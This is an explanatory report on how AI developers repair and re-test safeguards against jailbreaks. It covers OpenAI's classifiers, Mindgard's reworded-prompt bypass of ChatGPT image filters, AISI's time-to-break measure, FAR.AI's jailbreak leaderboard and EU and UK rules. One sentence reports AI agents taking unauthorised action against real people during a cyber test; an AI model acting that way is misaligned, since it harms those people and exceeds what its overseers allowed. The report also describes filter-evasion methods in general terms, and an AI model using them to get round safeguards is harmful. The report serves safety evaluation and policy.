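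OpenAI's repairs came in the same order as the cycle. For GPT-5.6, it strengthened the filters by adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. For Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same jailbreaks went through both stages.

A developer can also release a model despite a decline in a regression test. On difficult requests involving gore, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 70.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 87.7% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI noted the exception and released the model. The test left out the product's other safeguards, so users may not have seen the whole decline.

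### Which tests included images or sound?

OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests as prompts, conversations and computer tasks, and does not mention pictures or recordings. The table therefore lists them as text tests.

| Test | Models | Inputs | Filters switched on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak set | GPT-6 Astra and earlier models | Apparently text only | No |
| Attackers that adapt over several turns | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Apparently text only | No |
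| Replay of earlier jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | Apparently text and tools | Yes |
| AISI's rounds | GPT-5.6 | Apparently text and tools | Yes |
| Forbidden requests with a picture | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Text and images | Not stated |
| Replay of users' conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol | Multimodal conversations left out | No |

OpenAI also used this image test for GPT-5. It consists of forbidden requests that nobody has refined into working jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.1% for hate requests to 2.5% for extremism requests. OpenAI found no statistically significant decline from earlier models. It reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra did worse on hate but not by a statistically significant amount.

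OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final answer to each, and estimates how often it would break the rules. The method predicted that sexual violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, a change that a small test set could not detect. It could have been a useful check on images, but OpenAI excluded every conversation with images or sound.

The GPT-5.6 card has no section on audio input, so the improvement from 59% to 91.5% is evidence about typed cyber requests. Some of that improvement may carry over to words in a picture or a recording, since refusals often do, but OpenAI would have to run the same attacks in those formats to find out.

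### How Anthropic and Google make repairs

Anthropic relies heavily on filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It writes rules about what the model may and may not help with, has an AI generate examples from them, and trains the filters on those examples. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The method should make some repairs quicker, because Anthropic can revise a rule and generate new examples without collecting real attacks.

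Anthropic uses bug bounties to find what its filters miss. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme, which the company kept small so it could answer submissions promptly. When it ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new programme for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* attributes the order to a jailbreak and reports that Anthropic added a new classifier before restoring access. Anthropic also opened a public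 bounty for cyber jailbreaks and introduced a scale for rating them, from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

The 19-day suspension is a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can repair a filter, because the government decided when it could end. A severity scale could make such decisions less abrupt by distinguishing jailbreaks that yield harmless generalities from those that help with a real attack. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system. It has a team that investigates new findings around the clock, but it promises no deadline for repairs.

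Google (2026) combines further model training with filters and system instructions that apply only under certain conditions. Its Gemini team continuously runs automated attacks on the model. Google DeepMind (2025) credits this testing with much better protection against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while using tools. Google also monitors its products around the clock and runs a bug bounty.

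*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a filter, called a probe, that is similar to OpenAI's newer ones. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. This one detects requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers also used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probes and new attacks on them, and the early results were encouraging. If this works at scale, a developer could find and repair some weaknesses with little human effort.

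Most of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, weapons and hidden instructions. It shows that Anthropic and Google have a repair process, but reveals little about how well they repair image and audio filters.

### ChatGPT's violent images, May to July 2026

A public dispute between Mindgard and OpenAI provides more detail on images. The table draws on a BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished, and Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*.

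| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early May | Mindgard examined a prompt that people were sharing for its odd pictures. With a small change, it made ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexual images. |
| May | Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI and received only an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. |
| 11–12 June | Mindgard found that Grok had a related weakness and reported it. It again received an automated reply. |
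| Mid-June | The BBC contacted OpenAI, which announced additional safeguards against "this type of prompt". Mindgard found that further small changes still worked. |
| 14 July | Mindgard reported that a follow-up test had produced the same behaviour with only a minor variation of the prompt. |

Something similar apparently happened earlier in the year. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to get around ChatGPT's safeguards and produce sexualized images of real and invented people. Mindgard reported the bypass to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI told the BBC it had fixed a problem with nude deepfakes that Mindgard had found, but the researchers produced a new deepfake by another method.

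Mindgard sells red-teaming, so it benefits from publicity about weak safeguards. However, the BBC saw some of the images, and OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT could produce them. Mindgard also gives no success rates, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. OpenAI's changes may have made the attack much less reliable without stopping it, and a few successful examples can't rule that out.

### Why blocking a prompt does not close the weakness

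Mindgard takes the follow-up result as a sign that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such pictures. That is plausible but unproven, because a broader repair can also leave gaps, and OpenAI may have attempted one. Adepu reports in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* that the company was also working on how ChatGPT responds to this kind of request.

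If OpenAI's check on finished pictures was running when Mindgard made its requests, the violent pictures got past both that check and the prompt filter. The picture check doesn't depend on how the user worded the request, so blocking one more wording wouldn't fix that check, and anyone who found another way past the prompt filter could still obtain the same pictures.

An invented example shows how to tell the two kinds of repair apart. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last gives refusals of harmless requests.

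| Test | Before repair | Prompt blocked | Weakness mostly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt | 40% | 0% | 1% |
| 200 rewordings | 35% | 33% | 2% |
| Other routes to the same pictures | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The results on the reworded prompts show that the first repair accomplished almost nothing. It scores a perfect zero on the reported prompt, so someone who replayed only that prompt would prefer it. Testing the other routes matters because a filter may learn to recognize every version of one prompt without learning what the forbidden pictures look like.

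Blocking a prompt is still worthwhile when it is spreading on social media, since most people will copy it unchanged. The block gives developers time to make a better repair, but it is a mistake to record the weakness as fixed.

Mindgard found that the same prompt and its variations also worked on several other companies' models. A repair by OpenAI does not protect those companies' users, so a common format for jailbreak reports would be useful even if companies disagree about how severe a jailbreak is.

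### What quick repairs cost

Developers can often stop an attack fastest by blocking more of everything that resembles it. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It admits that this gets in the way of legitimate users, and it lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. For Astra, it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including interruptions to work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

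In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If users send 1,000 harmless biology requests for every forbidden one, Astra would refuse 37 more harmless requests per 1,000 and stop 0.167 more forbidden ones. That is roughly 220 extra refusals of harmless requests for each additional forbidden request stopped.

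The real ratio could be very different, because the 1,000 to 1 figure is invented and the test requests may be harder than ordinary ones. The trade-off may be worth accepting if the forbidden request could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for mildly violent pictures. A developer in a hurry may not have time to measure the trade-off.

OpenAI trained Astra with a more cautious refusal setting that it can switch on for accounts it considers high risk. This protects most users from overblocking, but it doesn't help against an attacker with a new account.

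A quick repair can also affect other layers in ways that nobody has tested. A new sentence in the system prompt may stop one attack but increase refusals elsewhere, as in the blank-image experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A service with two models, two interfaces and three kinds of input has 12 combinations to test. Adding five temporary filters that can each be on or off raises the total to 384, and a developer under pressure will test only a few.

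Some repairs also stop working when the model changes. OpenAI has to train a separate set of classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. Such a filter, if repaired for the old model, needs new training and tests before it can protect the new one, even if the policy and the known attacks are the same.

### Why released open weights can't be repaired this way

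All these repairs require the developer to control the service. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see those conversations and has no accounts to suspend. It can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have.

A developer cannot make people who run an open model use a filter. When Kharlapenko and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation classifier to an open image generator, they chose the threshold themselves and could have removed the classifier.

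A downloaded model includes its refusal training. This training belongs to a particular version of the model, and everything built on that version inherits it (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). Any weaknesses in the training are inherited too. If the next version is repaired, a company whose product uses the old weights doesn't benefit until it rebuilds the product. Even then, further training on the company's own data can weaken the repaired refusals, as Roh and colleagues found with harmless recordings.

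Updating the model may not help either. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to attack four generations of Google's open Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily. On Gemma 3 12B, 68.7% of attacks succeeded, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points across three runs.

Replaying an old attack adds little if the model's weights and settings stay the same, because the attack will keep working about as well as before. Testers should concentrate on new attacks, which can only add to what an attacker is able to obtain. Companies that host open models can still put filters around them and repair those filters as OpenAI does, but this protects only people who use the hosted version.

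## What do outside testers and regulators check?

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, objects in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that these comparisons show whether a product has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's product or a common standard.

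Attack success rates are hard to compare across companies, because a list of attacks that suits one product may not suit another. Some outside testers instead measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI counts the hours its experts need, and FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI's testers pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak that produces answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI published one pair of these times for biological misuse. Davies, the head of AISI's red team, gave two more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

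| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours (later system) |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harm | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The last row shows why none of these times should be treated as a measure of a whole product's safety. The same model was about 30 times harder to break for biological misuse than for other harms, because the company had concentrated its defences on biological misuse. Even within one type of misuse, AISI found some harmful requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

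The first row, a roughly 40-fold difference, has become AISI's best-known safeguard result. The UK government presented it as an improvement "between model generations", but AISI describes two leading systems without naming them or saying that they came from the same developer. The testers also broke the first system with an attack that was already public, whereas they had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes for the first system therefore exclude the time someone else spent finding the attack. A developer who blocked one well-known jailbreak could raise its time from minutes to hours without improving much else.

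Each figure also comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If the testers had the same chance of success in every minute, the figures for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Real searches don't work quite like that. The other comparisons make it likely that some systems are much stronger than others, but the number 40 is very uncertain.

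Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the experts' skill and what they learned from earlier systems, and it doesn't count the work done by their computers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature republished by The Indian Express, describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With better tools, an expert can try far more attacks in an hour, so a system that takes seven hours to break in 2026 may be considerably stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025.

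A beginner would need much longer than AISI's experts, at least until someone shares the finished attack. Even when the model complies, its answer may be wrong, or useless to someone without training. AISI argues that slowing attackers down is worthwhile because dangerous abilities eventually become cheap and widely available. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point and give society time to prepare.

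The AI Security Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it aimed to produce regular editions. Its website listed no second edition in November 2026. The New York Times feature reports one newer time, about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, but this can't extend the series on biological misuse because it concerns a different kind of harm.

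### A price for each model

FAR.AI measured cost by running the same attacks on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 known jailbreak techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

The researchers first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of that set. The table shows the results from July 2026.

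| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two costs are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found, so the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The average can mislead if most of the 63 jailbreaks are small variations on one idea. Someone who needs only one jailbreak would still have to find that idea first, which is harder than finding any one of 63 separate weaknesses.

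Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

$$\text{Cost} = \bar{c}\,\bigl[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\bigr] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of one attempt, and *N* is the number of combinations. The attacker first makes *K₁* = 8 attempts with each combination as a quick check. A share *s̄* of the combinations passes, and the attacker continues to *K* = 103 attempts with each of those. *W* is the number of combinations expected to pass both stages. *R* raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble one another.

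In an invented example, each attempt costs 2 cents, 100 of 1,000 combinations pass the quick check, 50 pass both stages and *R* is 2. Each combination takes 17.5 attempts on average, which costs 35 cents. If the successes were all different, the attacker would have to try 20 combinations, which would cost $7. Because the successes resemble one another, the estimate doubles to $14.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model. The announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested" is therefore wrong.

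The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. On the simple average, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break, at $24, but on the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four that FAR.AI broke. The ranking of the models, however, held under every change that Timm and colleagues made to their assumptions.

FAR.AI's headline claim of a gap of "over a hundredfold" compares $58 from the first method with $14,200 from the second. When the second method is used throughout, the two strongest models still cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

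### What $14,200 does and doesn't mean

When a search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers set *W* to 3. They chose 3 because a search that should produce three successes on average will produce none only 5% of the time. The result is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search, and a lucky attacker could pay less. The limit is the same for Claude, GPT and the biology results on Grok and Gemini, although the companies charge different prices. It shows how far FAR.AI searched, but little about what it would cost to break any particular model.

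A thousand attempts without a success rule out only success rates above about 0.3%, so if the random sample was representative, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. In Franco's tests, adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes against an unfiltered Claude Fable 5.

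The judge makes the test stricter than the 75% threshold suggests. Three automated checks had to agree before an answer counted as a success. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the combined checks counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold.

For biology, the judge missed a third of the successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, so the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok and Gemini could partly be a measurement error. These error rates are rough, because they come from only 60 successful biology answers in a sample that the researchers balanced for other purposes. There is also some evidence that the protection is real, since both companies' services blocked most plain biology requests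 before the model produced anything.

Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains in this way. Its perfect result may therefore depend heavily on filters, and is weak evidence of what the model would do without them. FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so the leaderboard does not measure how often services block harmless ones.

The dollar figures don't include labour, and AISI's hours don't include computing. An attacker using FAR.AI's method would also need its toolkit, which took experts time to build. Expertise also made much difference on the weaker models. On Grok, 6% of the random combinations became universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%.

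The leaderboard includes one useful re-test, in which FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on Grok 4.5. The red-teamer's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many as the older one. A re-test limited to biology would have shown only the improvement. For Claude and GPT, both the older and newer models had zero universal jailbreaks, so the test is too easy to show whether either company's safeguards changed.

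### Pictures, sound and newer models

One group of techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit converts requests into other forms, including pictures of the typed text. Timm and colleagues do not report results for pictures separately, mention no audio attacks, and scored only written answers. AISI does not say whether its timed attacks used images or sound. Neither measure is therefore evidence about how well an image or audio filter works.

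Images can matter even for biological misuse. AISI has tested whether models can help beginners solve laboratory problems from photographs, for example of bacteria growing in a dish. In mid-2025, models did better than human experts on these questions for the first time. Someone seeking dangerous help might now upload a photograph, which a text-only test would not cover. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership on voice AI security with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. By late November, it had not listed how long experts needed for jailbreaks that use speech.

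FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear. All four developers have released newer models since July, so the first results are of limited use to a customer in December. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a more recent comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, at the start of December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in material a model was processing succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Google's good result is consistent with FAR.AI's poor one for Gemini 3.1 Pro because the two tests covered different models and types of attack.

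The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in November. The draft covers only cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives zero to three points each for how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The attacker's gain is measured against the tools already available, so an unrepaired jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. That makes sense for deciding which repairs are urgent, but a falling score would not show that the safeguards had improved.

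### What EU law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on re-testing. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and to document the tests. Providers must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

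The Act sets no timetable for repeating the tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Grok's developer signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to these tests.

Signatories promise to run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as after a certain time or when a model gains new tools. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed the model or better test methods have appeared. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

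The Code also has deadlines for a first report after a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Consequence | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

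A jailbreak that a tester finds and reports would normally not trigger the reporting duty, because nobody has been harmed, but a sexual deepfake that seriously damaged someone's mental health might. Through this duty, regulators therefore learn about some of the harms that safeguards failed to prevent, but much less about weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

These rules fit image and audio filters poorly. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but gore and nudity are not on the list. A separate image generator may also fall below the computing threshold, in which case Article 55 does not require its provider to test it with attacks.

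Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through an API, or even to its source code. It can then order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance. These powers do not amount to a programme of testing every update.

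### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban affects re-testing differently from the duties in Article 55 because it depends on what a product does, regardless of how much computing went into training it. A general image generator is harder to judge than an app sold for undressing people, since its developer may forbid such pictures while some users still find ways to obtain them. That developer would want dated test results for every version, to show that its safeguards were working when a particular picture appeared.

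Existing tests provide little of this evidence. White Circle measured how often written prompts produced nudity, but a test for nudification would have to start from uploaded photographs of people who had consented. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so testers have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a filter recognizes a request for it.

### Testing by invitation in Britain

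Britain has no comparable AI law, and AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements, which can support repeated testing. AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as a continuing collaboration that is not tied to a single launch.

Outside testers can also lose access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest models. AISI had resumed testing models, including Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October 2026. A tester that loses access for several months may miss a whole version, and its next result will be hard to compare with its last.

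In August, Britain's AI minister said the government could legislate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further in early December in 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks. For now, he has only asked companies to cooperate.

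### Should independent tests be compulsory?

White Circle's founder wants governments to require independent testing. FAR.AI bases its case on the differences between companies. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, so the least protected model matters most. Developers would not identify that model by comparing their products with their own earlier ones. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on defences that some companies already use. It suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems, which would be milder than a law covering every developer.

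Outside testers also complain that they have little influence over what happens to their findings. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that in FAR.AI's experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a weakness is, decide alone when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded AISI, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

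Developers have reason to be wary of outside testing, because a thorough tester may need to see a filter's exact rules and its verdicts, as AISI did with GPT-5.6, and both would help an attacker if they leaked. AISI deals with this by leaving out the names of systems in its comparisons, but then customers can't tell which system took 10 minutes to break. Basic tests don't require such access. FAR.AI used the same APIs that any developer can pay for, so confidentiality is a better reason to restrict the deepest tests than to rule out outside testing altogether.

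Testers can also partly manage the danger of publishing attacks. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and gave the companies a full version before publication. Governments and established researchers can request that version. This protects the public better than publishing everything, but outsiders have to trust FAR.AI's account of what the attacks achieved.

The objection that results soon become outdated is harder to answer. All four companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's July tests, so a certificate based on those tests would not cover the latest ones. A law requiring one test before release would have the same weakness, because filters change after release. Repeating a small test after every important change would be more useful, but the companies would have to disclose those changes.

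Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected to government institutes using different methods. The same product could pass in one country and fail in another. A shared method would solve that if testers kept its attacks private and replaced them regularly.

Outside testing can cause harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. That risk is much smaller when testing an image filter, where the main dangers are the pictures and the attacks that produce them.

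The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which would help keep a private test set useful for the next round. But developers can still choose their evaluators, and they judge for themselves whether a new model is similar enough to an old one for the first exception to apply. The blank-image and audio fine-tuning experiments show how easily that judgement could be wrong for a channel that nobody has re-tested.
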